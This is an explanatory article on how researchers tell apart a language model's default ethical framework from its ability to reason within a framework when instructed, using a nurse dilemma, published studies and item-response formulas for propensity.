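# Does a language model's default ethical framework show preference or capability? Unprompted and instructed tests compared

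## Ethical frameworks, model defaults and the two ways of asking

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. People ask these models what to do about a sick parent, a dishonest employer or a friend's bad cooking, and the models recommend a course of action and give reasons. Those reasons usually fit, at least roughly, an ethical framework, which is a general account of what makes acts right.

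*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) had models from five families label the framework behind their own answers. At least 75% of the labels were either utilitarian (the best outcome decides) or deontological (duty decides), while virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism were less common. The mix varied by model, with Gemini 3 Flash labelling about 59% of its answers utilitarian and GPT-5.5 leaning furthest towards deontology.

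A model's default framework is the ethical framework, or mix of frameworks, that its reasons use when nobody asks for one. The model might rarely use other frameworks because it cannot reason in them, or because it doesn't do so unless asked. The difference matters to anyone who wants advice from a care ethicist's point of view, since adding a sentence to the prompt would produce that advice only in the second case. Researchers try to tell the two apart by posing the same moral question with and without an instruction to use a particular framework.

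### Five frameworks

Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone it affects, counting each person's welfare equally. On this view, a promise has no weight of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* attributes the wrong of breaking a promise to the effects on the people let down.

Kantian deontology judges an act by the principle behind it. Nobody may act on a principle that they could not will everyone to follow, or treat a person merely as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a lying promise, which breaks the first of these rules because if everyone lied whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise and the lie could not work.

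Virtue ethics starts from character. The right action is what an honest, brave or kind person would do if she also had the practical wisdom to see what matters in the situation. An honest person avoids a lie because it would be dishonest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), someone who avoids it only because honesty benefits her is not acting as an honest person does.

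Care ethics begins with relationships and people's dependence on one another. It looks for the response that meets the needs of the particular people involved and maintains their relationships. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* counts Nel Noddings and the psychologist Carol Gilligan as founders of the theory. Noddings rejected universal principles and argued that care must always fit its context.

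Contractualism, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Under this view, people's objections are weighed one at a time, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contractualism*).

Not all researchers use this list. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with marking criteria by 53 experts in moral philosophy, leaves out care ethics. Its fifth framework is contractarianism, which derives morality from the rules that self-interested bargainers would agree to. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains models to argue from an assigned framework, includes care ethics.

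### One verdict, several reasons

Suppose a nurse finds that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. The patient was not harmed, and the colleague begs her not to report it. A defender of each framework might answer as follows, with a verdict (the recommended action) and a rationale (the reason for it).

| Framework | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Report it | The ward can then fix whatever caused the slip, and the harm this spares later patients outweighs the colleague's distress. |
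| Kantian deontology | Report it | She could not will that every nurse hide errors on request, since nobody would then trust the records that such hiding relies on. |
| Virtue ethics | Report it | An honest and courageous nurse would not let fondness for a colleague draw her into a cover-up. |
| Contractualism | Report it | Patients could reasonably reject a principle that lets staff hide errors, and their objection is stronger than the colleague's fear of a reprimand. |
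| Care ethics | Hold off, and help the colleague report it herself | The patient and the frightened colleague both depend on her, and she can protect the one without abandoning the other. |

Four of the five reach the same conclusion, so a model that replied only "She should report it" would reveal almost nothing about its framework. Philosophers have long used cases of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces virtue ethics with the example of a person in need. A utilitarian would say to help because helping maximizes well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) draws the same contrast about telling the truth.

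The care ethicist's answer in the table also has a precedent. Gilligan discussed two children, Jake and Amy, who gave different verdicts as well as different reasons when asked whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his wife. Jake said yes, ranking the right to life above the right to property. Amy said no. She worried about what would happen to the wife if Heinz went to prison, and she expected the druggist to help once someone explained the situation to him.

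An unusual verdict isn't enough to identify a model's framework, though, because verdicts also depend on beliefs about the facts. An act utilitarian who believed that the hospital would sack the colleague and learn nothing from the error could tell the nurse to keep quiet. A care ethicist who thought first of the patient, the most dependent person in the story, could tell her to file the report tonight. Two models could therefore share a framework but disagree about the nurse, or agree about her despite having different frameworks.

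Even the rationale needs careful reading, because any plausible moral theory addresses consequences, rules and virtues, and theories differ in which of these they treat as fundamental, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. So mentioning future patients does not make an answer utilitarian. Rule utilitarians, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* describes them, judge types of action by their effects, and a rule utilitarian would object to hiding errors by asking what happens when nurses generally do it. A Kantian would object in nearly the same words, but because the principle defeats itself rather than because patients get hurt.

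A single answer can also move between frameworks. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) describes two models that both conclude a doctor may break a patient's confidence to prevent harm. One weighs consequences throughout, while the other starts with a duty, turns to character and ends with harms and benefits. Anyone classifying the second answer has to decide whether to pick one framework or record the mixture.

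### The two prompts and the scorer

The two ways of asking differ by one sentence.

| Neutral prompt | Instructed prompt |
|---|---|
| *(the nurse's story)* What should she do, and why? | *(the nurse's story)* What should she do, and why? Answer as a care ethicist. |

The left-hand version is spontaneous elicitation, in which the prompt neither names a framework nor hints at one, and the tester observes how the model responds. The right-hand version is instructed elicitation. Both need the words "and why", since without them a model may return only a verdict. *CORDA* (2026) uses the same basic design to compare ten models with and without explicit moral instructions, but it measures the actions that the models choose, so its results bear more directly on verdicts than on frameworks.

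Published tests differ in how much help their instructed prompts give the model. The neutral prompt in *MoReBench* reads "Provide corresponding reasoning and decision for the following scenario", and the instructed one adds a theory's name and a paragraph defining it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* tells the model that it is a scholar specializing in the framework and asks it to resolve the dilemma "strictly through the framework of" that theory. Reasoning well from a definition shows that a model can apply the framework, but reasoning well from the name alone also requires it to know what the framework says.

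Neutral wording is harder to write than it looks. Huang and colleagues asked models to reason in four steps and kept words such as "duties", "consequences" and "virtues" out of the instructions. At the third step, which asked for an evaluation "from multiple perspectives", utilitarian reasoning became the largest component in all three models they analysed. They concede that the phrase may have invited a weighing of costs and benefits. The nurse prompt is arguably slanted too, because "What should she do?" focuses on an act, while a virtue ethicist would sooner ask what sort of nurse she should be.

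A scorer then labels each answer with the framework it uses, or with how much of each it uses. The scorer may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or another language model. In the nurse's case, it would label the answer "patients could reasonably reject a principle that lets staff hide errors" as contractualist. Huang and colleagues had a language model divide 100 points among five frameworks for every step of reasoning, so a step might get 40 for deontology, 30 for utilitarianism, 20 for virtue ethics and 10 for contractualism. Their list followed *MoReBench* and did not include care ethics, so the model would have divided the points for the care ethicist's answer about the nurse among frameworks the answer does not belong to.

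Scorers can also grade answers instead of labelling them. In *MoReBench*, a language model judges whether each answer meets each of the experts' criteria, yes or no. In the part of the test devoted to theories, the experts wrote each set of criteria from within a single framework. The score there measures how well the tested model reasons within a given framework, such as Kantian ethics, but not which framework it would choose by default.

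### Where a default can come from

Developers first train a chat model to predict text from a vast body of writing, then train it further towards certain styles of answer, often by rewarding the replies that people rate highly. Either stage could produce a default. Models in *MoReBench* scored highest on utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, and the paper suggests that academic writing may contain more of these two theories, or that people's ratings in the second stage may introduce them indirectly. *MoralReason* (2025) found that a small model fresh from the first stage leaned towards virtue ethics, and suggested that patterns in its training text might be the cause. Further training then moved copies of the model sharply towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning. The second stage can also change measured skill. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026),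 models with only first-stage training scored well below their chat versions on a standard set of moral questions.

### Eight answers and ninety-two

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 dilemmas like the nurse's with the neutral prompt, and the scorer finds care ethics in 8 of the answers. The tester then adds "Answer as a care ethicist" and runs the same 100 dilemmas again, and the scorer finds care ethics in 92. Do these results show that the model prefers the other frameworks?

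The 92 is evidence of capability, meaning what a model can do reliably under some suitable prompt. It makes it hard to argue that this model can't apply care ethics, but it doesn't show how deep the reasoning goes. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) left the names of frameworks out of its prompts partly because a model given the word "utilitarian" may just respond with "maximize welfare", in which case the test measures obedience to a label. Similarly, a model could fill its answers about the nurse with "relationships" and "needs" while giving the same advice it would have given without the instruction.

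The 8 is evidence of propensity, which is what a model tends to do under a given kind of prompt, whatever else it could do. A preference here means a propensity to select one available option over others that stays stable when irrelevant details change. It implies nothing about inner experience. The neutral prompt may have triggered one habitual kind of answer without care ethics ever being a candidate, much as a bilingual waiter who answers an English question in English has not shown that he prefers English to French. *MoralReason* therefore seems to go too far in holding that a prompt without framework words makes a model decide "purely based on the moral preferences encoded in the model's parameters".

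The tester also hasn't checked whether the result is stable. If the 8 became 40 when she moved the nurse from a hospital to a nursing home, or put the colleague's plea before the error instead of after it, there would be no settled preference. The scorer could also be faulty. If it recognized care ethics only when an answer used the word "care", it would lower the 8 and barely change the 92.

The 92 neutral answers that did not use care ethics could be divided among the other four frameworks in different ways. If 85 were utilitarian, that would at least suggest a favourite. If there were 23 for each framework, the model would have no favourite and would merely use care ethics least. Care ethics is also the only framework the tester has instructed the model to use, so she does not know whether it could apply contractualism if she asked.

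## What a gap between default and instructed answers can prove

The tester in the nurse example found care ethics in 8 of 100 neutral answers and in 92 of 100 instructed ones. At least five things could keep a framework out of a model's neutral answers, and the instructed run rules out only some of them.

### Five explanations for a rare framework

The model may be unable to apply the framework. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring skills between models, calls a capability absent if a model needs training to acquire it, and latent if a prompt or an intervention inside the model can bring it out. If care ethics were absent in this sense, no wording of the question would reliably produce it.

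The model may also be able to apply the framework but not notice that it bears on the case. MINT Lab's literature review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025) that make this plausible. On standard ethical vignettes, language models generally did better than people without ethics training, but several did significantly worse than people on new stories that scattered the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better.

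A trained habit could have the same effect. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined how fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, changes small models internally. Fine-tuning rarely altered the models' underlying capabilities. The models usually learned a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training restored the capability it had hidden. If chat training works the same way on moral questions, a model could habitually weigh consequences while its ability to reason about care remains intact. This is an extrapolation, since most of the experiments used artificial tasks.

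The model might also stably select against the framework, which would be a preference in the sense defined earlier.

Finally, a refusal policy may hide a model's default framework. If the model only tells the nurse to consult her hospital's guidelines, the scorer has no rationale to label.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same model. The table shows which explanations each possible result rules out, assuming the scorer labels the answers correctly.

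| Neutral answers | Instruction | What the result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework rare | Succeeds | Inability | Not noticing, trained habit, stable selection against it, refusal policy |
| Framework rare | Fails | Not noticing, as the whole explanation, because the prompt names the framework | Inability, or a habit, selection or refusal policy strong enough to survive the instruction |
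| Framework common | Succeeds | All five, because nothing is keeping the framework out | Whether the model favours it or merely produces it from habit |
| Framework common | Fails | Inability, because the model used it unprompted | A badly worded instruction, or a framework name that the model misreads |

Success under instruction is more informative than failure. The tester's figures of 8 and 92 belong in the top row, which leaves four possible explanations, and a preference against care ethics is only one of them. If the second figure had been 12, she would have known less, because a model that can't do something can give the same answers as one that won't.

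### Ability as success when trying

Whether success under instruction shows ability depends on what "can" means. In a long philosophical tradition, someone can do a task if they would succeed by trying. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this to models, so that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried".

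Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he can, he would still make mistakes in a dark room without losing the ability. If he had already seen every vase with its label, he could sort them all correctly, but his perfect score wouldn't be evidence that he can spot forgeries. Many researchers implicitly hold that a model has an ability if it performs the task reliably under some set of conditions. That view allows for Kevin's mistakes in the dark, but it wrongly credits him with the ability if he only memorised the labels.

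So Harding and Sharadin add the conditional. It requires that under some background conditions, such as a prompt and settings for generating text, an output reliably succeeds if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task. "Trying" means only that this is the best explanation, so the account doesn't depend on whether models have intentions.

They also propose a test for it. An output is directed at a task if it changes when relevant details change and stays the same when irrelevant details do. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if he changed 23 to 24, so the model isn't adding.

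A tester could run a similar check on the nurse's story by making the colleague an agency worker whom the nurse has never met and who has already moved abroad. The care ethicist advised holding off because the colleague depended on the nurse, so the advice should now change, whereas it should stay the same if only the medicine is renamed. If the instructed answers still recommend sitting down with the frightened colleague after the colleague is changed, the model is using the vocabulary of care ethics without the reasoning.

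The conditional account also changes how to interpret the 8 neutral answers that used care ethics. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that were not directed at the task before it counts successes. Most of the 92 neutral answers without care ethics were presumably not attempts at it, so the procedure would discard them. The neutral run therefore contains very few attempts from which to judge the capability, while the instructed run supplies more. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about tasks that a model rarely tries.

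### How much of the work the instruction does

The prompt "Answer as a care ethicist" chooses the framework for the model, and choosing a framework is arguably a large part of moral reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, criticizes almost all of them for using tidy cases in which the morally relevant facts already stand out. It compares this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. Naming a framework helps the model even more, because it also tells the model what kind of fact to look for.

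*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, offers a useful way to separate the two contributions. Natural capability is a model's success rate on a step without help, and intrinsic capability is its success rate when the tester supplies correct answers to the earlier steps. If we treat choosing care ethics as the earlier step, the instructed run measures something like intrinsic capability.

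The neutral run does not measure natural capability, however, because nothing in the nurse's question makes care ethics the right choice. To measure it, the tester would need a question that calls for care ethics without naming it. For example, the nurse might ask how to look after both people who are relying on her, and say she doesn't want a ruling on who is right. If the model reasoned well about care here, it would not depend much on the instruction to do so.

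Given this objection, the 92 instructed answers don't show that the model recognizes when care matters. They do still count against a plain inability to reason within the framework, which is all the top row of the table requires. Similarly, a junior doctor who prescribes the right treatment after a consultant names the disease has shown that she can treat it, though not that she could have diagnosed it.

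The tester could narrow the possible explanations further with an intermediate prompt that asks the model to list the frameworks that bear on the nurse's case, choose one and answer with it. If care ethics appeared on most of the lists but in few of the answers, failure to notice it would no longer be a good explanation, and a habit or a preference would be more likely.

### Children who could rehearse but didn't

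Developmental psychologists found the same pattern in the 1960s. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967), in *Spontaneous and Induced Verbal Rehearsal in a Recall Task*, asked young schoolchildren to remember pictures. Children who repeated the names to themselves while they waited remembered more than those who did not. The silent children rehearsed easily when told to, and their recall rose to about the level of the others. When later given the choice, many of them stopped rehearsing.

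Psychologists call this a production deficiency. The child can produce and use the helpful words but does not do so spontaneously when the task calls for them. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* contrasts it with a mediational deficiency, in which a child says the right words at the right time but gets less help from them than an older child would. In that experiment, preschoolers encouraged to rehearse during a period set aside for it remembered more pictures, which suggests that the words helped once the children used them.

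A production deficiency is neither an inability nor a preference, because the children rehearsed as soon as someone asked them to, and nothing in the first round suggests that they had considered rehearsing and decided against it. A model that reasons about care only on request could have the same kind of deficiency. The counterpart of a mediational deficiency is a model that adopts the language of care but doesn't change its advice. To detect this, the tester has to check whether the instruction changed the advice in cases where the frameworks disagree.

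The children who gave up rehearsing are harder to classify. They had tried both ways and returned to the old one, which looks more like a preference. They may also have found rehearsal tiring, or not realized that it had helped. Kramer and Engle (1981) designed a study around that last possibility. Besides training children to rehearse, they varied whether the children were told what the strategy was and why it was useful, to see what would make the children use it on other tasks. A tester could similarly explain when care ethics is useful without asking the model to apply it. A large rise above 8 would suggest that the model had failed to identify when care ethics was relevant, although the explanation would also be a hint.

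Rehearsal raised the children's scores, so not rehearsing was a mistake. The analogy doesn't justify calling the model's omission of care ethics a "deficiency", because no comparable score shows that including it would have improved a utilitarian answer to the nurse.

### A formula for propensity

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that propensities need different mathematics from capabilities. More of a capability helps or at least does no harm, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, an investor will do badly by refusing every risk or by accepting every risk.

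The usual curve for capability comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for human tests:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is a positive number that sets how sharply success depends on the difference between θ and b. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time, and its chances rise as θ grows.

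The curve for propensity multiplies two of these functions:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Now θ is the model's position on a line between two opposite tendencies, such as seeking and avoiding risk. A model is likely to answer correctly when θ is between the lower limit b_l and the upper limit b_u. One factor shrinks when θ falls below this range and the other shrinks when θ rises above it, so the curve is hill-shaped.

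The remaining symbols are adjustments. a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the range, and it makes the sides of the hill steeper when the range is narrow. A equals 1/σ(a′r)², which makes the hill's peak exactly 1. At the edges of the range, the probability is close to one half. If b_u goes to infinity, the range has no upper limit and the formula becomes the capability curve.

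One of the paper's questions offers a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. The yellow car is the best choice. A language model put the acceptable range of colour bias at −2 to +2, where positive numbers mean a bias towards red. Under the formula with *a* = 1, a model with no bias would always choose yellow. A model at 1.28, Llama 3.2's default score, would choose it about 82% of the time, and a model at 3 about 17% of the time.

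The experiments used 1,412 multiple-choice questions on four tendencies: colour bias, risk aversion, extraversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). Twelve models answered them first with no system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the question), then under seven system prompts ranging from an absolute preference for one extreme, through neutrality, to an absolute preference for the other. For each run, the researchers found the θ that made the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

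This test also compares neutral and instructed prompts, but uses a number instead of a label. Most models moved as instructed. In 37 of the 48 pairings of a model with a tendency, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured one was at least 0.9. Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking by default, at −2.79, but its correlation on that tendency was 0.95. A model can evidently have a strong default and still shift readily when instructed, so a lopsided result under a neutral prompt is weak evidence of a firm preference.

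The reverse also happened with Nemotron, a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. It had almost no default lean on extraversion, at −0.14, but its correlation was only 0.12. Under the most extreme instruction to be introverted, it scored 2.74 on the sociable side. Its default lean was too small to explain that. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side of ultracrepidarianism even when the prompt pushed it towards overconfidence. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write that this shows either too little capability to follow the prompt or genuine resistance. Their formula can't distinguish the two, so the model belongs in the second row of the table above.

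They also tested whether propensities help predict a model's mistakes. On 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text, a classifier used the demands of each question to predict whether a model would get it right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding information about ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689 for models prompted to be neutral. On six existing benchmarks, propensity information improved predictions by 0.019 for a benchmark the classifier wasn't trained on, but made almost no difference for those it was. The gains are small, but they suggest that propensities provide some information that capability measures don't.

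None of the four tendencies is moral, and applying the formula to ethical frameworks would take some work. The formula relies on questions with a correct option, which the nurse's case lacks. Five frameworks also don't fit on a single scale, so describing a model's default would take several numbers.

### Competence and performance

Researchers use "competence" and "performance" for two different contrasts. Harding and Sharadin follow linguistics, where competence is the underlying ability and performance is the behavior on a particular occasion. In that sense, the 8 neutral answers are performance and are weak evidence about competence.

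Haas and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, define moral performance as giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as giving them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. Competence is a harder standard to meet. Even the 92 instructed answers could show performance without competence if the model was imitating how care ethicists write.

Snoswell and colleagues instead distinguish understanding moral concepts from acting on that understanding. They think current models understand far more than they act on, and call the difference a "capability overhang". A framework that a model can use but rarely does would be a mild example.

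Their survey also suggests that little of the literature bears on the question. All but one of the 69 papers tested verdicts, and 33 collected justifications. Only 13 tested whether a prompt could steer a model's moral outlook, so most could not have found a gap between default and instructed answers. Competence in Haas and colleagues' sense requires that a model's justifications actually ground its verdicts, and none of the papers checked this. The searches ended in July 2025, so the counts exclude later work.

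### When the default follows skill

Preference versus capability may be a false choice, because capability comes in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), on how training improves reasoning, treats a model's capability on a problem as its probability of solving it. Below a threshold close to zero, the model practically never succeeds, and above a much higher threshold it is reliable. In between, results vary from one attempt to the next. A model could be reliable in all five frameworks and still be better at some than at others, as the uneven scores in *MoReBench* suggest, so its default might be the framework it handles best.

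Most right-handed people can sign their name with their left hand if they have to, but their preference for the right hand still has something to do with skill.

A small difference in skill could also produce a very large difference in use. Suppose graders judged 97% of a model's instructed utilitarian answers to be sound, and 92% of its care-ethics answers. If training had pushed the model towards whichever framework earned slightly better ratings, it could end up utilitarian in nearly every default answer. So even if the default reflects skill, a default of 8 doesn't mean the model is bad at care ethics.

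If capability explains a model's default framework, the model should most often default to the frameworks it handles best under instruction, and a model that gets better at care ethics should begin to use it more often unprompted. But if frameworks ranked the same by skill and by unprompted use, that would not show which came first, since a model may be better at utilitarian reasoning because its training gave it more practice.

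Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made their questions easy so that a lack of capability would not obscure the tendencies they wanted to measure. A tester could do the same with moral dilemmas by choosing cases simple enough for the model to argue equally well in every framework, then running them with the neutral prompt. If utilitarian answers still dominated, differences in skill could not be the reason.

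## Measuring the framework a model uses unprompted

Testers have to ask a model something to observe its default framework, and the question will affect the answer. Researchers have used four main methods: reading ordinary conversations, asking open moral questions, forcing a choice and asking for reasons, and having the model label its own answer from a list of frameworks. Each successive method makes the answers easier to compare but puts more of the researcher's wording into the prompt.

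### Ordinary conversations

Researchers can study a chat model without writing prompts of their own by reading its conversations with users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this with over 300,000 conversations in *Values in the Wild* (2025). The study catalogued the values in Claude's replies, such as transparency, and found that they often mirrored values the user had already expressed.

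Models may mirror a user's framing, which makes it hard to tell whose framework a reply contains. If a nurse writes "I'd feel I was betraying her", a reply about loyalty and trust may only reflect her wording. If she writes "Could someone else get hurt?", the model may discuss future patients. A scorer would find care ethics in the first reply and utilitarianism in the second, although the nurse's wording prompted both. A researcher could look only at users who describe a problem without hinting at what matters to them, but there may be few of them.

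The mix of topics causes a similar problem. If many users ask about ageing parents and few ask about public policy, care ethics will look more common than it would in a balanced set of cases. A value also doesn't identify a framework, since a utilitarian and a Kantian can both prize transparency for different reasons. So although conversations are good evidence of what users encounter, they only weakly indicate which framework a model would use without cues from the user.

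### Open questions

An open question sets the topic but lets the model choose the form of its answer. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) began with four broad questions of this kind, such as "What is your ethical logic?", and tested models that included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next three questions gave the models a set of categories or concepts to work with.

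In reply to the broad questions, the models typically described a mixed procedure of identifying the people affected, comparing rules with outcomes, considering the cultural context, protecting rights and explaining the trade-offs. No single philosophical framework dominated.

The models' answers were much more uniform when the researchers supplied the categories. Asked to rank care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which one psychological theory treats as the foundations of moral judgement, all eight models put care and fairness in the top two places and purity last, and five gave exactly the same order. When the models were asked instead to organize 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions they chose themselves, no two produced the same scheme. Someone who saw only the rankings would conclude that the models had almost the same moral outlook. Some of that agreement must come from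 the format of the question, because there are far fewer ways to rank five items than to invent three dimensions.

A question about a model's ethics also elicits a self-description, which may not match how the model argues about a case. When the models were asked to place their own reasoning on a six-stage scale of moral development, they put most of it in the top two stages and spread human reasoning more widely across all six. Neuman and colleagues treat this as evidence about how models present themselves. A question like the nurse's is better for measuring a default framework, because the answer has to contain some reasoning about what to do.

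The same study also tested the models on dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger into the trolley's path. Seven of the eight models would pull the lever, mostly because it reduced the harm or the number of deaths. Six refused to push, on the grounds that this would be intentional killing or would use a person as an instrument. Gemini would push, and Mistral's model declined to choose in either version.

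So most of these models gave utilitarian reasons in the lever case and deontological reasons in the footbridge case, though both weighed five lives against one. Researchers would find a utilitarian default if they tested only lever cases and a deontological one if they tested only footbridge cases. Any statement about a model's default depends on the cases used, and researchers rarely have a principled reason for the mix they chose.

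The wording of a dilemma can also exclude a framework. When pressed to decide, all eight models answered that Heinz was justified in stealing the drug for his wife. Jake gave the same answer, and several models shared his reason, that life matters more than property. Amy's suggestion, that someone explain the situation to the druggist, was not available because in this version Heinz had already exhausted the lawful alternatives. If care ethics rarely appears in answers to such a question, the wording may be the reason.

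### Reasons before or after a forced choice

Many studies make the model choose between two options and explain its choice, which gives the scorer a verdict and a rationale in a predictable format. The researcher has to decide whether the verdict or the rationale comes first.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can spare only one of two groups. The groups contained one to five people and differed in age, gender, social status or fitness. In one condition, the models reasoned step by step before deciding, and in the other they decided before giving their reasons.

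A scoring system called MoralLens used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match the reasons in each answer to one or more of 16 rationales. Eight counted as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving the person with the most dependents. The other eight counted as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or following the law. The score was the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones, so it ranged from −1 to +1.

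Averaged over all the models, the score was 0.052 when the reasons came before the decision (about 53% consequentialist and 47% deontological rationales) and 0.230 when they came after it (about 62% and 38%). This difference between the two orders is a firmer result than the abstract's claim that reasoning before the decision tends to favour deontology. Some models do favour deontology in that order, but the average is almost even.

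Whether models reasoned or decided first also affected their decisions. When groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, although their reasons were more deontological. They scored 0.792 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, compared with 0.641 for deciding first. This may be partly because MoralLens counts egalitarianism as deontological. Models that appealed to egalitarianism more often also saved more people, presumably because five lives outweigh one if every life counts equally. But an act utilitarian also counts everyone equally, so an appeal to egalitarianism is a doubtful sign of deontology.

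Neither asking for reasons before the decision nor asking for them afterwards is obviously neutral. An instruction to think step by step encourages the model to list considerations it might otherwise have left out, while a model that has already chosen has to justify its choice. Samway and colleagues found that reasons given first were more strongly correlated with the models' decisions, and suggest that these reasons reflect more faithfully how the models decide. But the correlations are across models, so they don't show that any model decided because of the reasons it gave.

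The effect of order also doesn't consistently apply to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The researchers compared six of them with similar ordinary models told to reason first. Five of the six used more consequentialist rationales than their counterparts, which should not have happened if reasoning first simply made models more deontological. For example, QwQ 32B scored 0.18, while its counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored −0.09.

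The models' reasons also depended on the dilemma. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were the same size, such as one girl and one elderly woman, so that counting lives couldn't settle the case. With equal and unequal groups pooled, dilemmas about age produced mostly consequentialist reasons before the decision (a score of 0.364), and dilemmas about gender produced slightly more deontological than consequentialist ones (−0.143).

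MoralLens also has only two categories of theory. It classifies "save the vulnerable" as deontological, though it could reasonably count as care ethics, and it has no category for answers about courage or honesty. A model that reasoned mainly about care would be classified as deontological.

### A menu of labels

The most convenient method is to have the model label the framework behind its own answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* asked models for a verdict, a yes-or-no judgement, a confidence rating, a framework label, two or three sentences of reasoning and the principle applied. The models could choose from the same five frameworks as in the table about the nurse, plus "other", and they mostly chose utilitarian or deontological.

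This prompt names five frameworks before the model has written anything, so it isn't neutral by the definition used so far, although it doesn't favour any one of them. The list may cue the model to use care ethics, or lead it to label a mixed answer with the best-known framework. The label also comes before the reasoning, so the model can write reasons that fit the label.

The study's main purpose was to compare each model with its reasoning mode on and off (for Gemini, at its minimum instead of off). The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos, pairs of paraphrases, cases that differed only in someone's background, and current policy questions. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and the comparison used the majority answer.

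| Model | Verdict changed with thinking | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% of scenarios | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |

In all five models the label changed more often than the verdict, which suggests that the reasons are less stable than the conclusions. But the labels also varied when a model answered the same scenario three times in the same mode. This happened in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Taking the majority answer removes some of this noise, but some of the 9% to 19% is probably still due to chance.

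Thinking didn't push the models towards one framework either. DeepSeek's utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48%, and its deontological share from 46% to 47%. GPT-5.5's utilitarian share rose from 30% to 34% and its deontological share from 41% to 43%, while its contractualist and "other" shares fell. The other three models barely changed, and no single model's shift was statistically significant. Claude used an average of 33 thinking tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and Qwen used 2,639, so the comparison is weak evidence about which models thinking affects most.

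The study also tested whether the labels describe the reasoning by counting words associated with each framework, such as "duty" and "outcome", in the reasoning text or summary that each provider released. The most frequent framework matched the model's own label in at least 90% of cases for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's figure is based on only 25 of its 286 texts, because the rest contained none of the listed words. Claude tends to write phrases like "respecting the person's autonomy" instead of naming a theory, so its low figure may reflect the word list more than the labels. The study still advises against trusting self-labels without checking them against the reasoning.

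The written reasons show how much a default depends on the facts of a case. With thinking off, DeepSeek excused a theft by an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days, on the grounds that the parent had a duty to care for them. When the thief was a middle-class professional who just didn't pay, DeepSeek condemned the theft and cited Kant's categorical imperative. The verdicts are reasonable, since the professional had no comparable need. But a single label for DeepSeek's default would hide its use of different frameworks in the two cases.

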